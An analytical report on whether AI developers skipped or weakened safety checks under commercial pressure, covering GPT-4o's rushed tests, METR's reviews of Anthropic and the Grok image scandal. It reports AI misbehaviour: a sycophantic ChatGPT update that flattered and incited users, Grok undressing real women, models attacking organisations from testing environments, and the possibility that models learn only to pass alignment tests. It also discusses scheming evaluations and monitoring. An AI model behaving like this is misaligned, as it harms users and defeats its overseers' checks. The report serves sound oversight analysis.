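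Many workers do not report injuries, sometimes because they fear punishment, so a workplace with a bad culture can look safe in its records. Most of these studies also count fairly common injuries, while the worst accidents are rare, so the link between climate and a disaster such as Texas City could be stronger or weaker than −0.24.

### What AI developers write about risk culture

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a comparison of AI developers' cultures, though it compares their documents. It scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

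Three of the criteria concerned culture. For "tone from the top", or whether leaders commit themselves to managing risk, Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%. For practices that make staff aware of risk, the chip maker NVIDIA scored 75% and xAI and Anthropic 50%, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. For protecting employees who speak up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90%, xAI and Microsoft 75%, and OpenAI 25%. (SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write G42's framework, as it disclosed.)

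Companies could earn some of these points with general written statements, and by that standard BP would probably have scored well for its tone in 2004. NVIDIA got much of its credit for writing that it embeds "risk-aware practices" in daily work and holds regular safety drills. xAI got some for writing that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI, which is different from asking them whether deadlines lead to skipped tests.

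xAI shows how far a document can be from conduct. It scored three times as high as OpenAI for protecting people who speak up, although its former engineer's lawsuit alleges that it punished him for doing so. A better-established example is that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing test results. Stelling and colleagues cite this themselves, and warn that their method may overrate companies that promise much and do little, and underrate careful companies that write little down. They also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good.

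The scores are out of date for at least one company, because the study assessed a version of Anthropic's policy from before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

The documents are still useful as promises that outsiders can check. Anthropic committed to letting staff report violations anonymously and to not using non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. If it keeps these promises, its former employees' silence is better evidence of a sound culture than silence under OpenAI's old exit terms was. But the promises alone don't show that anyone at Anthropic feels free to speak.

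### What a staff survey would need

A developer that wanted to find out could copy much of what the Baker panel did. An outside organisation would have to run the survey and hold the answers, because employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will not trust a survey run by the personnel department. The survey should include contractors, who gave some of the most worrying answers at BP. Most people would have to answer, because if only a third did, the result might mostly reflect the views of those angry or frightened enough to reply.

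The results should be reported separately for safety researchers, product engineers and executives, since an average would hide the gap between them. Protecting anonymity makes this difficult at a small company. Under the panel's minimum of 15 people per group, the results for a testing team of 12 would be combined with those of a larger department, although the team's members may know the most about skipped tests.

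Questions about specific events are more useful than questions about values. Employees who are asked "Does the company take safety seriously?" may just express loyalty or resentment. An investigator could instead ask whether their team finished every test it had planned for the last launch and, if not, who decided to stop and what reason they gave. The investigator could then compare the answers with the test logs.

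Several developers would have to use the same questionnaire and repeat it at fixed times to provide the benchmark and baseline that BP lacked. Fixed dates matter because answers to a survey ordered after a scandal will partly reflect the scandal. Comparing people in the same job at different companies would partly correct for some developers hiring more people who worry about AI.

The company should also agree, before it sees the results, to publish them. Even then, anonymity would not remove every reason for employees to rate the company favourably. Employees with valuable shares in a company about to go public know that a damning result could lower the share price.

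### From a culture to a single decision

Evidence about culture is better for forecasting many decisions than for judging a single one. Suppose a developer with a weak culture skips a necessary test before 10% of its launches, and one with a strong culture before 2%. Over 50 launches, we would expect five skipped tests at the first company and one at the second, a difference that a regulator, an investor or a job applicant should care about. But if we pick one of the first company's launches at random, there is still a 90% chance that the company ran the test.

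The evidence is even weaker on what caused a particular failure. A bad culture makes several explanations more likely, including haste, poor training, confusion about who is responsible and a habit of ignoring alarms. Only some of these involve commercial pressure. Toledo also had a weak safety culture, according to the panel, and consultants had reported in 2004 that people there said cost and production consistently overrode safety, but the 2005 explosion happened at Texas City. To explain why it happened there, an investigator would have to look at the equipment that failed and the decisions people made about it.

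The Baker panel's terms of reference barred it from looking for the cause of the explosion or assigning blame, but it considered whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. That question is close to the fourth premise, that pressure was the reason. The panel had thousands of survey responses, hundreds of interviews and more than 340,000 pages of documents, though BP had kept back legally privileged papers and some e-mails. It concluded that BP had not always provided enough resources for safety, but that it had too little information to say whether the company had ever withheld them on purpose.

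## Skipped, shortened and weakened safety checks

Proving that a company deliberately underfunded safety is hard, as the Baker panel found at BP, because a budget results from many small decisions. A specific safety check is much easier to investigate because it has a date, a rule that required it, a person responsible for it and usually a record of the result. Almost no document could disprove the charge that OpenAI has a weak safety culture, but a review dated Friday would disprove the charge that the Deployment Safety Board did not review a certain model before its launch the following Monday.

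This kind of evidence is narrow, since one missed review shows little about how the company treated its other models. But it is usually the best evidence for the third premise, that the company dropped or weakened a safety measure.

Critics tend to describe any irregularity as a skipped test. At least five different things can happen to a check, and not all of them make a product less safe:

| What the company did | What the records would contain | Did safety suffer? |
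|---|---|---|
| Skipped the check | A release date and no result | Probably, if the rule covered that release |
| Shortened it | The usual tests in fewer days | Only if testers did less, or had too little time to think about the results |
| Did it after release | A result later than the release date | Possibly, until the result came in |
| Did it badly | A result on time that doesn't answer the question | Probably, but often through lack of competence |
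| Replaced it with a better one | An old test that stops and a new one that finds more | No |

A safeguard can also fail without anyone deciding to weaken it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, automated filters that screen for dangerous material, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The discovery worsened the risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could not have chosen to leave open a gap it didn't know about, so this is poor evidence that commercial pressure overrode safety, though a less hurried company might have noticed the gap sooner.

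### Microsoft's test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing search users in India before OpenAI had released the model. Farrow and Marantz describe the test in a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that Microsoft ran the test without clearance from the Deployment Safety Board and against OpenAI's advice.

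Kokotajlo had made much the same complaint in 2024, but he was relaying what colleagues believed, and Microsoft denied it. Campbell also described the release at the Musk trial. These accounts may share some sources, but a thorough investigation now supports the claim.

Microsoft says the rule that the board reviews such models before their "first release" was already in place, but the company could argue that a limited trial is not a release. That defence is weak when the people in the trial are members of the public who don't know about it, though someone at the company may sincerely have believed it. The board did review GPT-4 at some point, so the check was probably late, coming after the first people had used the model, rather than skipped.

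If OpenAI did advise against the test, the episode is mainly evidence about Microsoft, which critics rarely have in mind. OpenAI's part was to share a safety check that Microsoft could apparently ignore. Altman reportedly did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test, although the company's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* recounts that the release was one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss him. Here too, the directors' complaint concerned Altman's candour.

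The fourth premise, that commercial pressure was the reason, is harder to establish. Microsoft hoped to win users from Google, but that motive alone is weak evidence. If a manager wrote at the time that such a small trial didn't need clearance, confusion about the rule would be the better explanation.

The India trial is unusual because something did go wrong with the product. Semafor reported in February 2023 that during testing in India the previous year, Microsoft's chatbot had told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered questions there seemed not to know what users were talking about.

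The missing review may not have caused these messages. When Microsoft launched the service publicly in early 2023, American users got the same kind of belligerent messages. If the board had reviewed the model by then, its review did not prevent the behaviour, and an earlier one probably wouldn't have either. The complaints from India were a useful test result, but Microsoft seems to have done little with them.

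### The review that Altman allegedly tried to avoid

The second episode involved the later model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the lawyers had cleared it to skip the Deployment Safety Board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, according to a copy of The Verge's report posted on Techyes. Tokenfeed reports that she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

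Piedmont Exedra reports that the jury also heard a different version, when a lawyer asked his own expert, David Schizer, to assume a release without a safety review. A lawyer would ask such a question whether or not he could prove the assumed facts, so it is hardly any evidence that the release went ahead without a review. Someone who reads only a short summary of Schizer's testimony could easily think he had confirmed that the review was skipped.

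Murati is the better source, since she was chief technology officer and described her own actions under oath. However, Tokenfeed is a much weaker source than a court transcript. A review could also have happened after the release, which would make both versions partly true. The board's file should settle this, because it would give the date of the review.

On the present evidence, OpenAI probably did review the model, so the third premise fails for this episode even if Altman lied. What he told Murati may also have a more innocent explanation. The joint rule applied only to models above certain capability thresholds, and a lawyer might have remarked that a cheaper, faster version of a model the board had already seen could be exempt. Altman could have treated that remark as clearance. Murati's testimony counts against this, particularly since she gave it after speaking to Kwon, but the lawyer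 questioning her asked only about the truth "as you understand it". She also described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related".

If the review happened only because Murati called the lawyer instead of taking Altman's word, the check was weaker in practice than on paper, because a busier or more trusting executive would have let the model proceed without review.

### GPT-4o's week of tests

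GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That summer, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the framework's catastrophic-risk tests into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. They spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. One of them said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch", and added, "We basically failed at the process."

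OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke to the newspaper anonymously, confirmed that the tests had taken one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but thought a week was enough to complete them.

The representative said he realised in April that time would be tight and agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. By his account, the team also held rehearsals for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results internally, that the group would have limited time to analyse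 them.

The two sides therefore agree on how long the tests lasted and why, but still dispute whether a week was enough. Their agreement is more convincing than the number of critics, who may well have worked together, because the representative had every reason to deny the story if it was wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* repeated the story but added no new witness.

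The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because under the fallback plan OpenAI would launch some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found. It could plan a celebration without assuming that the newest version would pass. The source who complained may not have known about the plan. But the plan also meant that the tests could change which version OpenAI launched but not when, and it relied on the tests finding any problem within the week.

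OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which the company published on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, helps to separate what OpenAI compressed from what it didn't:

| Part of the process | Timing | Compressed? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk tests of the final version | A single week before launch | Yes |
| The Safety Advisory Group's analysis | Limited time before launch | Yes |
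| Tests of an earlier version | Before that week | Apparently not |
| Attempts by outside experts to make the model misbehave | Early March to late June | No, but they continued after the text launch |
| Tests by METR and Apollo Research | After the text launch | No, but they came too late to affect it |
| Release of the new voice features | Held back for more safety work | No |

More than 100 outside experts, speaking 45 languages between them, took part in the testing from March to June. These four months were mostly for a different purpose, which weakens them as a defense of the single week. In all four phases the experts worked with versions that answered in speech, and OpenAI asked them to concentrate on the risks that speech introduced. OpenAI did not release those voice features in May. The testing is good evidence that the company took time to test the voice product, but much weaker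 evidence that it took time to test whether the text model could help with weapons or hacking.

OpenAI announced the voice features early but later delayed their release so that safety tests could finish. The Decoder treats that delay as another sign of haste, though OpenAI was not cutting the tests short.

METR and Apollo Research, two independent testers of AI models, examined GPT-4o only after people were already using the text version. METR gave it 77 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Apollo concluded that it was probably not capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. The results were reassuring, but alarming ones would have come too late to prevent the launch. The timing may not have broken any rule, because according to the Washington Post, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for outside auditors only if the risks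 were high enough.

### What the results can prove

GPT-4o met the "medium or lower" rule. The Safety Advisory Group rated it low for cybersecurity, for biological and similar threats, and for autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion.

Some of the results were so far from dangerous levels that running the same trials for another three weeks would have added little. Given ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, the model solved 19% of the high-school ones, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks that would require it to copy itself and acquire resources without help. A model that could do these tasks 5% of the time would have only a 0.6% chance of failing all of 100 independent trials.

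More time could also have helped testers get the best performance from the model, by giving it better tools, rewording instructions or training it specially for the task. Without this work, a dangerous model can look harmless. OpenAI did use special training in some tests. For the biology test, it built a version that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and compared people using it with people who had only the internet.

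GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. That put the model barely into the medium category for persuasion. The rule would have blocked the launch only if the model had reached the high category.

GPT-4o's passing is not good evidence that one week was enough. A harmless model would pass even a careless test, and many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass. To learn whether a week of testing catches dangerous models, OpenAI would have to spend a week testing a model with a known dangerous ability.

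The system card is also an imperfect record of what OpenAI knew on launch day. In one experiment on GPT-4o's voice, researchers surveyed more than 3,800 people about their political preferences and followed up a week later. That could hardly have fitted into a single week with all the other tests, so at least some of the published results must come from work done outside that week. OpenAI wrote that it tested the model throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". Dates beside each result would show which ones the Safety Advisory Group had seen when it made its recommendation.

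The GPT-4o week is strong evidence for a modest version of the subordination claim. To keep a launch date, OpenAI gave its catastrophic-risk tests less time than its own testers thought best. Held said the company would allow more time in future, and the representative recalled the team's conclusion as "Let's not do it again". Neither would have needed to say this if the schedule had been fine. It is much less clear whether users ended up less safe. Lawsuits over ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users also rely on this week, but the rushed tests were about hacking, weapons, persuasion and autonomy.

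### Does shorter mean worse?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests. That explanation is plausible for some kinds of test. A computer can put thousands of fixed questions to a model overnight and mark the answers, which might once have taken a team several weeks. If the company runs the same questions and checks the marking, the shorter test is just as good.

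Other work is much harder to speed up. A study that asks whether people have changed their minds after a week takes at least a week. Experts need time to look for dangers that nobody has thought of, and reviewers need time to think about an odd result.

An invented example shows how much testing time can matter. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and a team of experts has a 5% chance of finding it on any given day. The team has a 30% chance of finding it in a week and a 95% chance in 60 days. Ten such teams working separately for one week would have a 97% chance. A company can therefore make up for a shorter test by using more people, but only if the teams don't all try the same things and the flaw doesn't take a month of use to appear.

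Automation and commercial pressure would shorten testing in different ways. If automation explains the shorter times, the number of tests should stay the same or rise, slow human studies should take as long as before, and testing should take about as long whether or not a rival is about to launch. If pressure explains them, the slow studies should shrink or disappear, and testing should be shortest before the most competitive launches. A list of each model's tests, with start and end dates, would help distinguish the two explanations far more than the total number of days. Automation does not explain the GPT-4o week well, because the people who ran the tests blamed the schedule.

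By 2026 the number of days between finishing a model and releasing it had become a worse measure of caution. Developers use powerful models internally before releasing them to the public, which is why Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models. OpenAI's models attacked other organisations from inside its testing environments, so a longer period of badly monitored testing could have led to more harm. Some tests have also stopped being informative. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

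Rules about releasing a model don't necessarily cover its use inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that one of the company's newer safety frameworks has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. An outsider can't accuse a company of skipping an internal check that it never promised to make.

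Developers have also slowed down earlier, during training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. A count of testing days before release would not capture these slowdowns. It also would not capture a problem she considers more basic, the lack of settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught their models to do well on those tests.

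In its June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic reviews of a whole company more promising than one-off tests at each release. Such reviews are also less affected by launch deadlines, because a manager who wants to release a model soon has no reason to hurry inspectors who come every six months.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had a chance to try this with Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic published its second report, which covers February to July, in August 2026. In it, the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

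On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their conclusion could therefore stop holding as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable model.

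Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes after receiving the company's comments but did not change any conclusions.

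In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. It agreed that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports of a model automating any important field. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". No employee would resign over such a small mistake, and an outsider without the survey data would not have found it.

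Reviews like these avoid several weaknesses of insiders' accounts. METR does not speak out because of anger or fear, and it publishes even when it mostly agrees with the company, so its agreement is some evidence. It works from documents rather than memory. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also supplied unredacted drafts, and METR could question staff. Unlike a former employee, who can describe only what they saw, a reviewer can request missing material.

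But a reviewer who depends on the company for access is not fully independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it inspects. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons to want a second inspector with legal powers, but weaker reasons to dismiss METR's findings, since friendship and dependence would bias it towards leniency and its October review was not especially lenient.

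Because Anthropic could veto the review, its publication tells readers only that it was not bad enough for Anthropic to stop it. A company with that power might allow a critical review and suppress a devastating one. METR's finding that risk was low also doesn't settle whether Anthropic had given up any safety for commercial reasons, because a company can drop a necessary test while its models are still too weak to do much damage.

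Closer inspection could address that question. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees, and wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they inspect. Amodei had described the evaluators' job as including checks on whether a company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator with such access at OpenAI in May 2024 could have read the test logs for GPT-4o and asked the Safety Advisory Group how much time it had had to study them.

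In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. But the deeper access led METR to think it plausible that Anthropic's models had by then crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

The public still can't check most of the reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Readers have to take METR's word for what that evidence contained, as they would an insider's. Unlike an insider, though, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic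 had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

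## Product failures and what caused them

Records can show that a company dropped a safety check, but not whether dropping it did any damage. To find that out, an investigator has to start from a particular failure and trace its causes. Critics often start instead with a rushed launch and blame it for whatever went wrong afterwards.

### From a failure back to a decision

Linking a failure to an earlier decision takes five steps:

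1. Describe the failure exactly, including which version of the product did what, and when.
2. Find the check that should have caught it.
3. Ask whether the company dropped or weakened that check, or never had it.
4. Ask whether the full check would have caught the problem and stopped the release.
5. Ask why the company dropped it.

Many accusations skip the steps between the first and the last. The accusation about the homework chatbot's leak, for example, gets no further than the second step, because the cancelled medical test would not have covered the storage system. Blaming the week of hurried tests before GPT-4o's launch for the model's later effects on lonely or distressed users has the same weakness.

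A dropped check and a failure can also occur separately:

| | A failure occurred | No failure occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **The company dropped a check** | The dropped check may be the cause, but only if it would have caught this failure | The third premise still holds, and the company may have been lucky |
| **The company kept its checks** | The checks were inadequate, someone ignored the results, or nobody foresaw the problem | Weak evidence of care, since a harmless product passes even poor checks |

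The top right cell, where a company dropped a check and the launch went well, gets the least attention because people rarely investigate successful launches. These cases can still be good evidence that commercial pressure overrode safety, because that claim doesn't require a failure. A check that never existed belongs in neither row because the company couldn't have dropped it, even though a careful firm might have had it.

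### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. The new version was extremely sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who asked in jest whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

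According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

ChatGPT's flattery lasted much longer than the April update, which OpenAI rolled back in less than a week. Altman was already getting strange e-mails in March from people who believed the chatbot understood them as nobody else did, and the version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The update can't explain conversations that took place before it or months after it, so it was at most a minor factor in the deaths alleged in lawsuits.

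OpenAI ran several checks that could have caught the problem with the update. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about subjects such as suicide. Employees who specialise in the model's behaviour also spent time talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them said it "felt" slightly off.

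None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules told its models not to flatter users, as Fortune pointed out. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that work on such a test was under way, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was therefore behind a rival and had no way of enforcing its own rule. But its release process had never included a sycophancy test, so OpenAI had not dropped one.

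The vibe check, by contrast, did exist, and OpenAI launched the update despite the result. Accounts differ on how clear that result was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy, which the newspaper places before the launch. The dates of the messages would show whether the executives overrode a specific warning or a vague feeling.

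### Would a full check have stopped it?

OpenAI had a sycophancy test by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. A test that can separate those two models could probably have detected the problem with the withdrawn GPT-4o update, which ordinary users found ridiculous within a day or two. But OpenAI did not publish a score for that update, and the published scores don't show how much worse it would have done than its predecessor.

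A bad score on a sycophancy test might not have prevented the launch either. Before the April failure, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, not to block releases. If, for example, a sycophancy test had an 80% chance of flagging the update, and a flag had a 50% chance of stopping it, the missing test would have had a 40% chance of preventing the failure. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, raises the same doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, where he asks what the test would have shown, though he thinks the company should definitely have had it.

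The vibe check is the easier case because OpenAI had the result before the launch. If the executives had acted on it, the update would not have gone out that week. OpenAI admits this and calls the launch "the wrong call". The admission is credible because the company published it within days, even though it made the company look bad. The admission is also good evidence for the fifth premise, that a product failed as a result, if overriding the testers counts as weakening a safety measure. OpenAI did not treat the model's personality as a safety matter at the time, though it does now.

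### What the usage figures add

OpenAI says it launched the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". That reason could describe either a commercial decision or an ordinary attempt to make a better product. A charity offering a free chatbot would also want to know which version people preferred, and might make the same mistake.

Later reporting makes the commercial explanation more likely. Four employees told the New York Times that people in the trial were more likely to return daily to the new version. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update. OpenAI's explanation lists "usage patterns" among the things its trials measure, but doesn't mention daily returns as a reason for the launch. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company watches whether users return because that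 shows ChatGPT is useful.

A rise in daily use doesn't by itself show that an update is good for people, and OpenAI had some reason to know this. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may simply use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone.

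*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article, which reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. According to the article, some staff warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued because it was so popular. One person who had worked on the model described the effect on daily users as a "'wow' bump". That remark is about GPT-4o's training in general, not the April update, but it shows that the company stood to gain daily users from the method.

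OpenAI's staff gave several technical explanations for the failure. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account added that several changes that had each looked beneficial separately might together have weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer who blamed the standing instructions the update launched with. These explanations differ on how the model became sycophantic, but all are compatible with either motive for releasing it.

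For the April update, there is strong evidence that pressure existed, that leaders responded by tracking daily use, and that the product failed after they overrode a warning. The third premise holds only if the vibe check was a safety measure. The claim that they overrode the warning because of commercial pressure remains an inference, though a reasonable one. The update plausibly caused harm in those few days, but that harm is hard to separate from any that other versions may have caused.

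Two kinds of record would help show why OpenAI launched the April update. One is what executives wrote when they weighed the trial results against the testers' unease. The other is any earlier case in which testers objected to an update that did not increase daily use. If OpenAI held those updates back, it probably launched the April one because of usage. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states demanded the company's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.

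The rollback is some evidence against the charge that OpenAI always puts growth first, since the company withdrew a version that had done well in its trial. But users were publicly mocking that version by then, so a purely commercial company would have withdrawn it too. The choice of replacement is more revealing, because OpenAI went back only as far as the March version, although Altman acknowledged that the "last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI knowingly accepted some sycophancy in return for a more capable product, though a company under no commercial pressure might have done the same.

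Two messages that critics often cite as proof of motive came too late, like the Ford memo, to explain the approval of the April update. They are excellent evidence for the first two premises in late 2025. In October 2025, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT, though by then OpenAI had also said it had changed its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence.

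The same Wall Street Journal article reports that executives overruled employees who wanted to postpone a model called GPT-5.2. This resembles what happened in April, but these employees wanted more time to improve the model, and the article does not say they thought it was unsafe.

### Grok's sexualised images

The harm from xAI's failure is far easier to establish. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used its chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared in revealing clothing or sexual poses. Many of the results appeared on X, Musk's social network, where thousands of people could see them. Those images are enough to establish that the women were wronged, without any internal documents. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show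 children. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" made by Grok.

The check that should have caught this is equally obvious. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that the biggest AI companies have typically placed strict limits on creating or editing such images. One person who worked with Grok's image generator estimated that, from spring 2025, it complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. At that rate, a tester who made three such requests would have had a 99.9% chance of at least one succeeding. In June, a post on X about the problem got more than 27 million views. A full check would therefore almost certainly have caught the problem with Grok, though it is hard to say whether one would have caught the problem with the ChatGPT update.

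The public could not see whether xAI had removed a safeguard or had never thought of one, and the former employees' accounts are most useful on this point. According to three people, xAI originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, to avoid teaching it to produce such content. Two people said the instruction had changed by summer 2025. This is fairly specific evidence for the third premise, that the company dropped or weakened a safety measure.

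Former employees also said safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. But two people said those teams struggled to work out whom to contact at xAI, which merged its editing tools into X in December. Some warnings may therefore never have reached anyone who could act on them, which would point to bad organisation. xAI's own safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. In early December, three senior people responsible for safety and the model's behaviour announced that they were leaving.

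Most of these sources are anonymous and spoke after the scandal, when anyone who had worked on Grok might have wanted to say they had seen it coming. The Washington Post's documents are less subject to hindsight bias. The newspaper obtained a form from spring 2025 on which staff were asked to agree to work with sexual content. It also verified the instructions that Grok's website gave to its companion characters, including one to create a connection that left users "wanting more right now". These documents support the employees' account of a turn towards sexual material, though neither is about editing photographs. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment.

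xAI's reason for loosening its limits is less certain, though the commercial explanation has good support. Two people said that in meeting after meeting Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which records how long people spend talking to the chatbot. Grok was far behind ChatGPT in the app rankings, and Musk wanted to catch up.

But Musk also has a long record of opposing what he regards as censorship. KEYT reported that one source told CNN he had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. *Is safety is 'dead' at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) reports that a former employee told The Verge that Musk was actively trying to make the chatbot "more unhinged". These two reports may share sources with the Washington Post, so they don't add much independent support, but they describe a motive that doesn't depend on revenue. If Musk would have removed the limits even without any rivals, xAI gave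 up safety because of his convictions rather than commercial pressure.

Musk's preferences and commercial pressure probably both contributed, and they are hard to separate because xAI also used an "edgy" chatbot to stand out from competitors. The most useful evidence would be a case where the two conflicted, such as a restriction that Musk disliked but that would have attracted more customers.

Grok's downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same days of December. This increase is a poor guide to motive, because nobody at xAI could have known in the summer how the scandal would affect downloads. The company's response once the harm was public is more informative, because by then it could not claim that it had failed to foresee the problem. It first limited image generation to paying accounts. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer undress images of real people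 (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). However, the block applied only where such images were illegal, and the Washington Post found that users in the United States could still make them.

The evidence has a different gap in each case. Outsiders know a great deal about how the company made its decision on ChatGPT, but they can't easily say what harm those few days did. With Grok, the harm and the missing safeguard are clear, but people dispute why the safeguard was missing.

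### Inferring a culture from a failure

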